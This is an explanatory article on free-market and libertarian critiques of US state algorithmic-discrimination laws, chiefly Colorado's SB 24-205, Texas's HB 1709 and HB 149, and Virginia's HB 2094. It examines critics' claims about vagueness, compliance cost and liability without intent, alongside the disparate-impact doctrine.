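# Libertarian critiques of algorithmic-discrimination laws such as Colorado's AI Act

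## Colorado's 2024 law and its first free-market critics

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 17 May 2024, was the first broad US state law on discrimination by artificial intelligence. It covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care, and it required the companies that build and use them to look for discriminatory effects before anyone complained. Legislators in other states introduced similar bills. Free-market writers objected that such laws were vague and costly and made companies liable for results regardless of intent. The Colorado law never took effect. Legislators moved its start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, according to Manatt's *CO Enacts “High-Risk” AI Law Regulating Deployers and Developers*, and Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, in May 2026, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI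 regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

### What the law covered

The reach of SB 24-205, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), depended on a few definitions. The statute defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that arose from using AI and disadvantaged people because of a protected trait. Protected traits included age, race, sex, religion, disability, limited English proficiency, reproductive health, genetic information and veteran status. The definition excluded a company's testing of its own system for bias and the use of a system solely to widen a pool of applicants to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

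The words "treatment or impact" come from two categories in American discrimination law. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating someone differently because of a protected trait, as when a lender charges Hispanic borrowers more because they are Hispanic.

Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, even if nobody intended to discriminate. For example, a lender that marks down applicants from certain postcodes may refuse far more Black applicants than white ones without ever looking at race. The dispute in such a case is usually about whether the postcode predicts repayment well enough to justify the result. Public Justice's *Disparate Impact* argues that the doctrine is needed because many victims have no evidence of what anyone intended.

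In *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act*, a brief for the Future of Privacy Forum, Rice, Lamont and Francis (2024) concluded that the definition appeared to cover both categories. They also pointed out the word "unlawful", which may mean that the sponsor wanted to confirm that existing civil rights law applies to AI, without prohibiting new kinds of discrimination. Summaries of the law often omit the word, which makes the law look much more radical.

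Most of the duties applied only to high-risk systems, meaning AI systems that made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in making one. A consequential decision was one with "a material legal or similarly significant effect" on whether a Colorado resident got something, or on its cost or terms, in eight areas: education, employment, lending and other financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted in making the decision and could alter the outcome. This was a low bar, since the output did not need to have changed the outcome.

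The Colorado General Assembly excluded narrow procedural tasks from the high-risk category, along with eighteen kinds of everyday technology, from calculators to spam filters. But a listed technology still counted as high-risk if it was a substantial factor in a consequential decision, so the list excluded very little that the main definition had not already excluded. Rice and colleagues guessed that the sponsor included the list for clarity and to win over doubters.

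### How the duties applied to a refused loan

Suppose a software firm builds an AI credit score and licenses it to an online lender that has 200 employees and is not a bank. (Banks and credit unions counted as compliant if their regulators already examined them under equivalent or stricter rules on high-risk AI.) A Colorado resident applies for a loan, and a loan officer sees a low score and rejects the application. The score assisted the decision and could have changed it, so the system is high-risk even though a human made the final decision.

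The software firm is the developer, the party that builds or substantially modifies a system. It had to tell the lender the score's foreseeable uses and known harmful ones, summarize the kinds of data it used to train the system, and explain how it had tested for discrimination and what the system's known limits were. It also had to publish a summary of its high-risk products and how it managed their risks. If it learned that the score had probably caused algorithmic discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every lender it knew to be using the product. It could withhold trade secrets.

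The lender, which the law calls a deployer, had more to do, much of it before anyone applied. It needed a risk management programme setting out the people and procedures it used to find and reduce discrimination risks. The programme had to be reasonable when judged against a recognised framework, such as that of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The lender also had to write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, discrimination risks and safeguards, and repeat it every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. It had to check annually that the score was not causing discrimination. These duties applied before anyone had shown harm, and they became a main target of the critics.

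Before deciding, the lender had to tell the applicant that an AI system would play a part in the decision and what the system was for. If it refused her, it had to state the principal reasons, how and how much the score had contributed, and the type and sources of the data behind the score. It also had to let her correct wrong personal data and appeal the refusal, with human review of the appeal where technically feasible. If the lender discovered that the score had caused algorithmic discrimination, it too had 90 days to notify the attorney general.

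The applicant could appeal an adverse decision without alleging discrimination. The Colorado Technology Association, an industry group, complained in a letter to Polis that people could appeal any decision "simply because it was adverse" (The Colorado Sun, 2024). That describes the text accurately, although a lender could equally see the appeal as an inexpensive way to catch a wrong address or someone else's debt. The applicant could not sue under the Act, which gave individuals no right of action, but she kept any claims she already had under older laws.

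Beyond these specific tasks, developers and deployers each had a general duty to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Rice and colleagues contrasted this with bills in California and the District of Columbia that would have prohibited algorithmic discrimination outright. They thought the Colorado duty probably did not amount to strict liability, which applies no matter how careful a company has been. On that reading, a lender that took reasonable precautions would not have breached the duty even if its score produced a discriminatory pattern, though it might still have broken an older civil rights law.

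A company that complied with its specific duties and any rules the attorney general issued had the benefit of a rebuttable presumption, meaning that a court would assume it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise. A company that had violated the law could still defend itself by proving that it had found and cured the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and that it otherwise followed a recognised risk framework. A company's risk programme could be measured against either the NIST framework or the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, but the wording of the defence joined the two with "and", so a company had to follow both unless it relied on an equivalent framework.

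The law exempted small deployers from only some of its duties, though the usual shorthand is "an exemption for firms under 50 employees". A lender with fewer than 50 full-time staff did not need a risk programme, an impact assessment, an annual review or a website statement. This exemption applied only if the lender did not train the system on its own data, used the score as the developer intended, and gave consumers any comparable impact assessment the developer had supplied. The lender still had to take reasonable care, give consumers notice and reasons, and offer them correction and appeal. The law had no exemption for small developers.

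Only the attorney general could enforce the law, and a breach counted as an unfair trade practice under Colorado's consumer protection statute. According to the text on FindLaw, that statute sets a maximum civil penalty of $20,000 per violation, or $50,000 if the victim is elderly. Each consumer or transaction counts as a separate violation, so a lender that failed to send the required notice to 500 applicants would have faced a theoretical maximum penalty of $10 million. Five years before the AI law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protection Act* (2019) had raised the general maximum tenfold and the maximum for elderly victims fivefold to reach these amounts.

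### Polis signs "with reservations"

The bill passed the House 41-22 and the Senate 28-7. Its main sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, had drafted it with Connecticut senator James Maroney so that the two states would have matching laws. The Connecticut bill died after that state's governor threatened a veto. According to TSS Colorado's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*, Rodriguez continued alone despite calls from the Polis administration and others to turn the bill into a task force.

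Polis, a Democrat who had been an internet entrepreneur in the 1990s, signed the bill and attached a letter listing his objections. He wrote that laws against discrimination generally target intentional conduct, but this one departed from that practice by "regulating the results of AI system use, regardless of intent". He asked legislators to reexamine the idea before 2026. Colorado Newsline's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations* (2024) quotes that passage and his worry about "a separate anti-discrimination framework for AI systems only". Supporters of the law disputed his premise because federal employment law already covered disparate impact.

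He also objected to the law's "complex compliance regime" of reports, notices and appeals. He thought state-by-state rules would hold back innovation and competition, and he wanted a federal remedy. JD Supra's *Colorado’s First of its Kind Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* quotes him asking the legislature to amend the law if Congress did not displace it with "a needed cohesive federal approach". Still, he said the guardrails, long lead time and limits in the final version were adequate for him to sign it.

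Some people thought the law too weak. The attorney general's office had testified that the bill had too few guardrails. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told The Colorado Sun that the law's enforcement provisions were very weak and its small-business exemption far too broad. He also said the bill basically came from model legislation by a company that sells human resources software. Workday, which sells such software, said it had worked with legislators in Connecticut and elsewhere but not in Colorado. It congratulated Polis on the signing, so businesses evidently disagreed about the law.

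### Thierer's response

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, focused his first commentary about the law on the governor's signing statement. In *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates*, published by the institute, he wrote that the statement read as if it could have been a veto notice and called it a "cogent and accurate assessment" of the burdens to come.

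He took Polis's remark about intent as support for two arguments. The first was that plenty of law against discrimination already exists, so governments should use existing agencies, rules and court remedies before creating new bureaucracy. The second was that oversight should look for real instances of systems that discriminate, focusing on "actual algorithmic outputs and outcomes" and leaving the underlying models alone. He predicted that Colorado's approach would become a bureaucratic fishing expedition. Logan Cerkovnik, who runs a Denver AI company, raised the same worry with Colorado Newsline, asking whether the state was moving "from actual discrimination to the risk of discrimination before it happens".

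Polis's and Thierer's arguments are less consistent with each other than Thierer's essay implies. Polis objected that the law judged results without regard to intent. Thierer praised this objection but also asked regulators to judge results. The two positions are compatible if Thierer mainly opposed the law's advance duties and wanted the state to wait for a discriminatory outcome and then apply existing law. But some existing law treats an unjustified disparate impact as discrimination, so preferring existing law does not settle whether intent should matter, and Thierer does not resolve that question in his essay.

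Several trade groups also favored relying on existing law. The National Association of Attorneys General's overview of the Act records that the Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association asked for a veto and for stronger enforcement of existing consumer and civil rights laws. They argued in part that it is difficult to pinpoint where a discriminatory outcome begins, since the cause may lie deep in the training data. That difficulty is real, but it is greater for a refused applicant with a lawyer than for a developer with full access to its own system, and documentation written in advance is one way to narrow the gap.

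Thierer warned that small AI providers, especially open-source developers, would struggle with "mountains of new red tape, such as mandatory impact assessments". Impact assessments are a poor example, because the Colorado General Assembly assigned them to deployers, and a small firm that only built systems did not have to write one. His wider point is stronger, because developers of high-risk systems had to supply documentation whatever their size, even if they gave the systems away.

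At the end of the essay, Thierer expected Colorado's law to inspire copies and a patchwork of conflicting rules, and he endorsed Polis's plea for federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. His model was the federal policy of the mid-1990s, which he said largely kept states and cities from regulating computing and online commerce and helped make American technology companies dominant. He did not specify what a federal AI framework should contain.

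### Who the critics are

"Libertarian" suits some of these critics better than others. The Cato Institute and the Reason Foundation, which publishes *Reason* magazine, both call themselves libertarian. The Reason Foundation followed the Colorado law into 2025, when it pressed Polis's office about reports that he supported a federal moratorium on state AI regulation. R Street describes its aims as free markets and limited, effective government, so "free-market" is the safer label for it. Thierer's commentary relies on existing laws to address private discrimination, whereas some libertarians oppose any such law.

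The libertarian label fits Dean Ball least well, although he became the best-known critic of the Colorado model. Ball was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, and wrote the newsletter *Hyperdimensional*. Mercatus lists among his publications essays on Michael Oakeshott, an English philosopher usually counted as a conservative. After a policy fellowship at Fathom, an AI policy organisation, he joined the White House science office in 2025 as a senior adviser and co-wrote the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He then became a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, and the conservative Heritage Foundation also lists him as a visiting fellow.

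Ball published his main writing against the Colorado model before he worked for an AI developer. He joined OpenAI in July 2026 as head of a new team called Strategic Futures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026). Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) describes him as a vocal critic of both the industry and governments. Within weeks of his arrival, a senior Pentagon official publicly attacked his views on regulation, according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026). Ball wrote that America needs some AI policy, but he objected to the kind Colorado had chosen.

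## Early 2025: the case that the bills were too vague and too costly

Ball set out that objection in two essays in early 2025, when legislators in about a dozen states were considering bills like Colorado's. The January essay, in Hyperdimensional, went through a Texas bill clause by clause. A month later, *The EU AI Act is Coming to America* (Ball, 2025) argued that bills of this kind would cost more than they were worth. Thierer testified against Virginia's HB 2094 in January and Connecticut's SB 2 in February, citing Ball both times.

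### Seven uses of AI in hiring

Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, introduced the Texas bill, HB 1709, the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*. Texas later enacted a much narrower law aimed at intentional discrimination. Like Colorado's law, HB 1709 required reasonable care, risk policies and impact assessments for AI that was a substantial factor in a consequential decision, but it defined a substantial factor more narrowly. The company had to consider the AI output when making the decision, and the output had to weigh more heavily than any other factor and be likely to alter the outcome.

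Ball welcomed the last condition but thought the bill still covered far too much. He listed seven ordinary ways an employer might use AI in hiring and said each would require an impact assessment. No court ever applied the Texas bill or Colorado's 2024 law, so the table gives only a plain reading of their wording.

| Use of AI | Texas HB 1709 | Colorado SB 24-205 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the job description | Probably not covered: candidates' qualifications weigh more | Probably not covered: it does not help judge any applicant |
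| Targeting job adverts | Arguable: depends on whether showing an advert is a "decision" | Arguable, for the same reason |
| Screening out bots | Arguable: covered if the filter alone turns away a real person | Arguable, for the same reason |
| Filtering applicants | Covered if the software decides whom the employer sees | Covered |
| Scheduling interviews | Not covered: the time slot rarely affects who gets the job | Not covered: a narrow procedural task |
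| Extracting facts from CVs | Probably not covered: the employer weighs the facts themselves | Arguable: an error could change the outcome |
| Setting the salary | Covered if the employer mostly follows the software's figure | Covered even if the figure is one input among several |

Ball's count of seven treats every step of hiring as a separate decision. The advertising algorithm is the main factor in deciding who sees an advert, because nothing else contributes, but it is a minor factor if hiring is treated as a single decision. HB 1709 did not specify which approach to use, so an employer would have had reason to worry. However, the employer might not have had to assess the advertising system, because the social media platform was arguably the company "deploying" it.

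The bill had a worse ambiguity that Ball did not mention. It covered decisions about a consumer's access to employment, but its definition of "consumer" left out anyone acting "in a commercial or employment context". A literal reading could exclude job applicants, which would take all seven uses out of the bill. A court would probably have avoided a reading that made the employment clause pointless, but companies could not have been sure of that.

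Ball also overstated some of the bill's paperwork requirements. He warned that frequent updates to language models would keep companies rewriting their assessments. The bill required a new assessment every year, but an update required an extra one only if it was a deliberate change that raised the risk of discrimination. One assessment could also cover a set of comparable systems. Somebody would still have had to check each update. His criticism about open-source software was stronger. The bill defined the term in two different ways, and its exemption required developers to take reasonable steps to ensure that nobody could use their system for high-risk decisions without substantially modifying it. That is a demanding requirement for anyone who gives away a general-purpose model.

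Ball estimated that an employer could face fines of $350,000 to $1.4 million over the seven uses. He did not show his calculation, but both figures fit the bill's range of $50,000 to $100,000 per violation. Seven violations at the minimum fine come to $350,000, and fourteen at the maximum come to $1.4 million. Fourteen would mean two violations per system, such as failing to write an assessment and failing to follow a risk plan. If only the filtering and salary tools counted, the same method would give $100,000 to $400,000.

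Both calculations leave out the bill's grace period. The attorney general had to give a company 30 days' notice, and the company could avoid a fine by fixing the violation and documenting the fix. The employer in Ball's example, which did not know about the law, could have written its missing assessments after receiving the notice and paid no fine. But the bill set higher fines, of $80,000 to $200,000 each, for violations that could not be fixed, so a company whose system had already done irreversible harm might have paid more than Ball's per-violation figure.

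### Vague terms and ways out

In *R Street Testimony in Opposition to VA HB 2094*, Thierer (2025) called terms in the Virginia bill such as "consequential decisions" and "substantial factors" "remarkably ambiguous". He predicted that entrepreneurs would have to wait for officials to interpret them in a "highly politicized permitting process". The bill that the General Assembly passed, the *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), did not require permits. Companies would write their own assessments, and the attorney general could demand to see them during an investigation.

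Thierer also didn't address the narrowest part of the bill, which was already in the version introduced that January. An AI output counted as a substantial factor only if it was the "principal basis" for the decision, meaning that the company used it without human review or without "meaningful consideration by a human". Fisher Phillips' *Virginia Lawmakers Pass AI Discrimination Law* identified this test as the difference from Colorado's law, under which an output could count even if a person made the final decision. Under the Virginia test, most of Ball's seven uses would not have been covered if a recruiter had given the output meaningful consideration. It is hard to say how much consideration is enough, though a recruiter who spends four seconds on each rejected CV has probably not met the standard.

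The duty of care in Connecticut's SB 2 called for companies to use reasonable care against "any known or reasonably foreseeable risks" of discrimination. In *R Street Testimony in Opposition to CT SB 2*, Thierer (2025) objected that almost any algorithm poses some theoretical risk, and quoted a letter in which Colorado entrepreneurs called predicting the risks of general-purpose AI "essentially impossible". Reasonable care is a familiar standard, as Ball acknowledged, but when courts apply it to icy pavements or surgery they rely on many earlier cases, and there were few about AI. A large company can pay lawyers to guess how a court will rule, while a startup without a lawyer may avoid the product.

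Colorado's experience partly supported the critics. A task force spent months reviewing the 2024 law and reported in January 2025 that there was still "firm disagreement" over the definition of "substantial factor" and the duty of care. Ball concluded that Colorado did not know how to implement its own law. But part of the disagreement was about how much the law should cover, which clearer drafting would not have resolved.

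Consumer groups worried instead that the bills were too narrow. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) and the Consumer Federation of America wrote to Virginia's senators, asking them to close loopholes in the definitions of "high-risk" and "substantial factor". Consumer Reports (2025) predicted "high levels of non-compliance" if the loopholes remained. Under a narrow test, a company can privately decide that a human has the final say and do nothing to comply, and applicants can't find out that it made that choice.

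Their precedent was New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, which requires employers to publish bias audits of some automated hiring tools. The city's rules apply mainly where a tool's output replaces human judgment or outweighs every other criterion, much like the Texas test. Lucas Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted audits and 13 had posted the required notices. They could not tell how many of the rest were breaking the law, because an employer that considers itself outside the law does not have to say so. Ball acknowledged that even cursory human review could take a business outside the New York law, but he argued that the wider definitions advocates wanted would cover trivial uses. A legislature could partly meet both objections by listing the covered uses, such as ranking or rejecting applicants, so that employers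 and regulators would not have to work out what a "factor" was.

### How European were the bills?

Ball thought the states were importing the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that imposes duties according to how risky an AI use is. He showed that the Virginia bill exempted the same four kinds of system as the EU law in nearly the same words, including those that perform "a narrow procedural task". He traced the likeness to a working group of state legislators convened by the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that many technology companies fund. The organisation denied coordinating the bills, and Ball admitted that nobody could say who had led the drafting. The legislators certainly knew one another, as the organisation itself cited a forum that featured bill sponsors from Colorado, Connecticut, Texas and Virginia.

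Laura Caroli tested the comparison in *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. She argued that the bill borrowed European concepts but left out most of the burden. She agreed about the exemptions and found close borrowing in the rules on labelling AI-generated content, but she counted nineteen requirements and obligations for developers under the EU law and two under Virginia's. The EU's fines for breaching high-risk duties can reach €15 million, while Virginia's maximum was $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 if wilful.

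Two of her findings help the critics. Virginia and Colorado both left autonomy out of their definitions of AI, so they risked covering decades-old software that the EU might exclude. Virginia also put more duties on deployers than on developers, and deployers are often schools and small companies with little technical expertise.

Ball argued that the American bills could be worse than the EU's in one respect, because they created negligence liability in a country with many lawsuits. He said that Virginia's bill let individuals sue, but the version that passed a week after his essay expressly ruled that out.

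### The cost estimates

Ball based his cost figure on an estimate by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, that complying with the EU's AI Act could add up to 17% to the cost of an AI system. He reasoned that similar laws would have similar costs, and presented the figure as an addition to "any corporate spending on AI", with 5% to 15% as the more normal range. He thought the true cost might be higher because CEPS made its estimate before ChatGPT, when most AI systems had a single purpose.

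CEPS had already objected to that use of its number in 2021, when *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* corrected another think tank for applying 17% to all AI investment. The figure applied only to high-risk systems, which CEPS assumed to be a tenth of the total, and only to companies that did not already meet any of the requirements in their normal business. The 5% to 15% range on the same page is the European Commission's estimate of the share of AI systems that would be high-risk, not of the cost of compliance.

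For a company that spends $1 million a year on AI, a 17% compliance cost on all of that spending would be $170,000. If only a tenth of the spending goes to covered systems, the cost is $17,000, or less if the company already tests and documents them. A company that sells only hiring software would still face nearly the full $170,000. Ball's best reply is that a tenth is too low because of general-purpose models, and CEPS accepted that others might dispute that assumption. At 40% coverage, the cost would be $68,000. Ball's argument about cost therefore depends heavily on his argument about scope, and the narrower definitions in Texas and Virginia weaken both.

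The best-known estimate for a single state seems to contain the mistake that CEPS corrected. Chamber of Progress, which CIO Dive describes as an industry coalition backed by dozens of technology companies, said that HB 2094 could cost Virginia's AI businesses $290 million. Its founder, Adam Kovacevich, used the figure in an article for Cardinal News without explaining how the group had calculated it. He valued Virginia's AI sector at $1.71 billion in the same article, and 17% of that is $290.7 million, which suggests that the group applied the CEPS percentage to the entire sector. The National Law Review later reported an industry estimate of "nearly $30 million" for developers. Applying the 17% to only a tenth of the sector would give about that figure, although the article does not explain the analysts' method.

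Other estimates were even looser. The Virginia Institute for Public Policy (2025), which opposed the bill, estimated that it would cost a small business between $10,000 and $500,000 a year, a range too wide to plan around. In August 2025 the Common Sense Institute (2025) projected that Colorado's law would lead to the loss of roughly 40,000 jobs. It assumed that the law would raise costs by 1% in six industries, then used REMI, a commercial model of regional economies, to estimate the effect on employment. The model cannot show that the law would cause that 1% increase. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, arguing for federal action, reported a similar national projection that laws like Colorado's could lead to the loss of up to 713,000 jobs by 2030.

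Official figures covered only the government's own costs. Thierer cited a state estimate that Virginia would need two lawyers and an investigator, at $425,475 a year, and complained that no agency had studied the effect on business. The Connecticut Office of Fiscal Analysis's *OFA Fiscal Note* (2025) put the cost to the state's attorney general at up to $295,000 in the second year. Thierer's complaint was fair, because legislators were voting on duties for thousands of companies with no independent estimate of the cost to those companies.

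### How large was the harm?

Ball also argued that the bills would do little good, because algorithmic discrimination was not a big enough problem to justify them. His first example was facial recognition. The *Washington Post* had found eight false arrests after faulty matches, across thousands of arrests, and prosecutors had dropped the charges in every case. Eight is a minimum, since a person wrongly arrested may never learn that software suggested the match. Ball acknowledged that he knew of no study comparing these errors with ordinary police mistakes, and said only that he would bet on the software. Colorado's eight areas of consequential decision did not include arrests, and the example is very weak evidence about software that ranks job applicants or prices loans.

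His other example, much closer to the subject, was software hospitals had used that recommended less care for Black patients. Its developers had trained it on past spending, and less had been spent on those patients. Ball called the system poorly designed and asked whether it justified imposing something like the AI Act on the whole economy. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2019 that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

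This large effect came from a choice that must have looked sensible, since cost is easy to measure and usually rises with illness. The researchers worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. Ball could cite this as a repair made without a new law. But the researchers found the fault only because they had the patients' records, the scores and the later outcomes. Testing before use is most valuable in cases like this, because a patient who missed out on extra care had no reason to suspect a score, let alone complain about one.

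Experiments on hiring have found smaller effects, in different directions. Jiafu An and colleagues (2025) gave five language models about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned names. The models scored women higher than similar men but Black men lower than similar white men, and the researchers estimated that these differences would change the chance of being hired by one to three percentage points. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture, and found gaps of up to 12% in interview rates, in favour of Black and female candidates. Both teams tested general-purpose models under artificial conditions, so the results do not show how often actual employers discriminate. They suggest that a company has to test its own system because it cannot guess the direction of a model's bias. They give less support to the annual reports and risk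 policies that these bills included alongside testing.

### The Virginia veto

HB 2094 passed the Virginia Senate by 21 votes to 19 and the House by 52 to 46, according to the Virginia Public Access Project. Its sponsor, Democratic delegate Michelle Lopes Maldonado, told Pluribus News that she had been balancing "often diametrically opposed" perspectives. Under the bill, companies could have 45 days to cure a violation, and those that followed a recognised risk framework were presumed to have met the related requirements. Insurers, banks and health care providers had broad exemptions. The bill also exempted health care recommendations that a provider had to act on, which would probably have covered the hospital software that Ball described. It had no exemption for small businesses, as Davis Polk's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill targeting algorithmic discrimination* noted.

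Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed the bill on 24 March 2025. He gave reasons close to Thierer's in his veto message, *Governor's Veto* (2025). He wrote that existing laws already protected consumers, that the bill's "rigid framework" could not keep up with the industry, and that the burden would fall hardest on startups without large legal departments. He did not cite the $290 million or any other cost figure. Caroli attributed the veto to Republican politics and the Trump administration's opposition to regulation. The House sustained the veto on 2 April. Connecticut's SB 2 passed the state Senate in 2025 but went no further, according to Engine's *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork*.

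EPIC had opposed the Virginia bill too. Its *Virginia Legislature Passes Weak AI Bill Full of Loopholes* (2025) complained that the bill only required companies to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, rather than prohibiting it, and let them escape liability if their documents were in order. EPIC wanted a prohibition, coverage for workers, fewer exempt industries and a right for individuals to sue. Nearly all of these changes would have made the bill more objectionable to Ball and Thierer. When Youngkin vetoed it, EPIC told the privacy professionals' association IAPP that it was pleased (*Virginia governor vetoes AI bill*).

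## 2025 to spring 2026: the dispute over liability without intent

Better drafting could have addressed some of the critics' complaints about cost and vagueness. It was harder to settle their disagreement with the laws' supporters over whether a company should be liable for discrimination that nobody intended. American employers have faced that kind of liability since 1971, when the Supreme Court decided *Griggs v. Duke Power*. Duke Power, a utility in North Carolina, required a high school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black workers far more often than white ones, and the company had not shown that they were related to job performance. The Court held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on employment discrimination, prohibited the requirements regardless of the company's intent.

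Congress wrote the disparate-impact doctrine into Title VII in 1991. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, sets out the stages of a claim. The worker first shows that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group. The employer can then defend the practice by proving that it is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". The worker can still win by showing that the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative that would have met its needs.

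### A worked case

Suppose an employer uses software to screen 100 men and 100 women for warehouse jobs, and 60 of the men and 42 of the women pass. The women's pass rate is 70% of the men's. Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 80%, as evidence of adverse impact. Six more women would have had to pass to reach that threshold.

The ratio is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the employer broke the law. In a small group, a low ratio could easily be due to chance. If six of ten men and four of ten women passed, the ratio would be 0.67, and one more successful woman would raise it above the threshold. With 100 applicants of each sex and the same pass rates, chance would produce a gap this large only about once in a hundred times, so the employer would need an explanation.

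An employer may be able to prove business necessity if its software tests whether applicants can lift the boxes that the job involves. It would have more trouble if the software marked people down for gaps in employment, which are more common among women who have raised children, and nobody had checked whether those gaps predict poor work.

### Do the bills depend on the doctrine?

In his January 2025 essay in Hyperdimensional, Ball said that the Texas bill and its counterparts "depend upon disparate impact to operate in the first place". If a state prohibited only intentional discrimination, he argued, the advance duties would be pointless, because companies would write documents that amounted to "I am not intentionally discriminating against people". He also thought the reliance on disparate impact was a political problem for a Republican bill, since the concept was tied to the fight over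 diversity programmes.

Several of Colorado's duties would have been useful even without liability for unintentional discrimination. A lender could give notice and reasons, correct errors and hear appeals without comparing Black and white applicants, and SB 26-189 later kept duties of this kind. But there is little reason to require bias testing, which looks for unequal results, unless unequal results can be unlawful. A test can still help to prove intent. It may reveal that a model uses sex directly as an input. If an employer learns from a test that its software selects women at 0.7 times the rate of men, and keeps the software because it prefers men, the test result is evidence against the employer.

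Ball was right about what most legislators wanted. The Harvard chapter covers 75 AI bills introduced between January 2022 and September 2024, and about 82% of the bills focused on discrimination required testing or auditing of a system's outputs. Supporters wanted more than notice and appeal because, as the chapter explains, a successful appeal corrects one decision without changing the software.

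### Had Colorado departed from its own law?

Soon after Polis signed SB 24-205, the Reason Foundation's *Colorado’s attempt to regulate AI harms innovation, won’t protect consumers* argued that the law's definition of algorithmic discrimination "departs substantially from current anti-discrimination law". According to the commentary, plaintiffs in most Colorado cases had to prove intentional conduct, but under the new law "statistical patterns of inequities" would be enough. The foundation wanted legislators to return to a definition based on intent, much as Polis had suggested when he signed.

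The second part of the claim is wrong on the most natural reading of the statute. The definition covered only "unlawful" treatment or impact, so it would probably have excluded a ratio of 0.7 justified by a proven business necessity. The first part is closer to the truth. The employment section of the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act prohibits employers from refusing to hire someone "because of" a protected trait and, unlike Title VII, does not spell out a disparate-impact test, although Colorado courts often follow federal decisions when interpreting the section.

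Businesses in Colorado could be liable for unintentional discrimination before SB 24-205. In 2021 the state prohibited insurers from using algorithms that produced disproportionately negative outcomes for a protected group, beyond what the insurance risk justified. Most Colorado employers with at least 15 workers could also face disparate-impact claims under Title VII. SB 24-205's duty to look for such effects in advance was more clearly new.

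The Reason Foundation also wrote that companies would carry the burden of proof in any enforcement action. That was true of a company claiming to have found and cured its own violation, but a company that had met its specific duties began with a presumption in its favour. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wanted Colorado to remove that presumption because it might make discrimination harder to prove.

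### Discrimination that nobody intended

Supporters base their case for the doctrine on how AI systems work. Even if a developer deletes race from the training data, a model can reconstruct much of the same information from substitutes, called proxies, such as postcodes, schools and incomes. According to the Harvard chapter, AI systems are far better than people at finding such correlations, so a rule that only prohibits using race as an input can protect a biased system by making it look neutral. In 2015, Amazon discovered that a tool it had built to screen CVs was penalizing women's applications.

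Applicants are unlikely to notice any of this. In the warehouse case, each of the 58 rejected women knows only that she was rejected, and only the employer or its supplier can calculate the 0.7. EFF valued impact assessments because they require companies to look for problems. Without that duty, companies would have no need to act until an individual came forward. The Reason Foundation objected that nobody had documented a case of AI discrimination in Colorado. That is a fair point about the legislators' evidence, but one would expect few documented cases if the people affected cannot see the pattern.

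The doctrine may also cover less discrimination than its supporters hope. An employer can argue that its model optimizes for a real business need, and the Harvard chapter concedes that this defence could protect many proxies. Meanwhile, laws against intentional discrimination can sometimes apply to algorithms. In 2022 the federal government accused Meta of intentional discrimination because its software disproportionately showed housing adverts for majority-Black areas to Black users. Meta settled and agreed to add a second algorithm to rebalance the audience. But this took a Justice Department lawsuit, and few rejected applicants have that support.

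### Texas and the Trump administration turn against it

Ball had warned that the Texas bill would allow disparate-impact claims unless its definition explicitly excluded them. The enacted law, HB 149, came close to doing so. It prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class, and a disparate impact is not enough by itself to demonstrate that intent, according to Davis Polk's *Texas governor signs Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025). The discrimination provision exempts insurers and federally insured financial institutions, and the law does not require private companies to write impact assessments. Governor Greg Abbott signed it on 22 June 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

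Under HB 149, the Texas attorney general could not win the warehouse case with the ratio alone, but could use it to support other evidence, such as an email about preferring men. The rejected women could still bring a disparate-impact claim under Title VII or the employment provisions of the Texas Labor Code, which HB 149 left in place.

Critics of government discretion have less reason to like the Texas law's investigative powers. Ferraro and Saber (2025) point out in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation* that a single unverified complaint lets the attorney general demand information about a system's training data, performance and known limitations. Companies then have 60 days to cure a violation, and they have a defence if they substantially comply with the NIST framework. Ferraro and Saber expect many companies to face review and few to face punishment. A cautious company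 will therefore still keep records, although Texas does not require them in advance.

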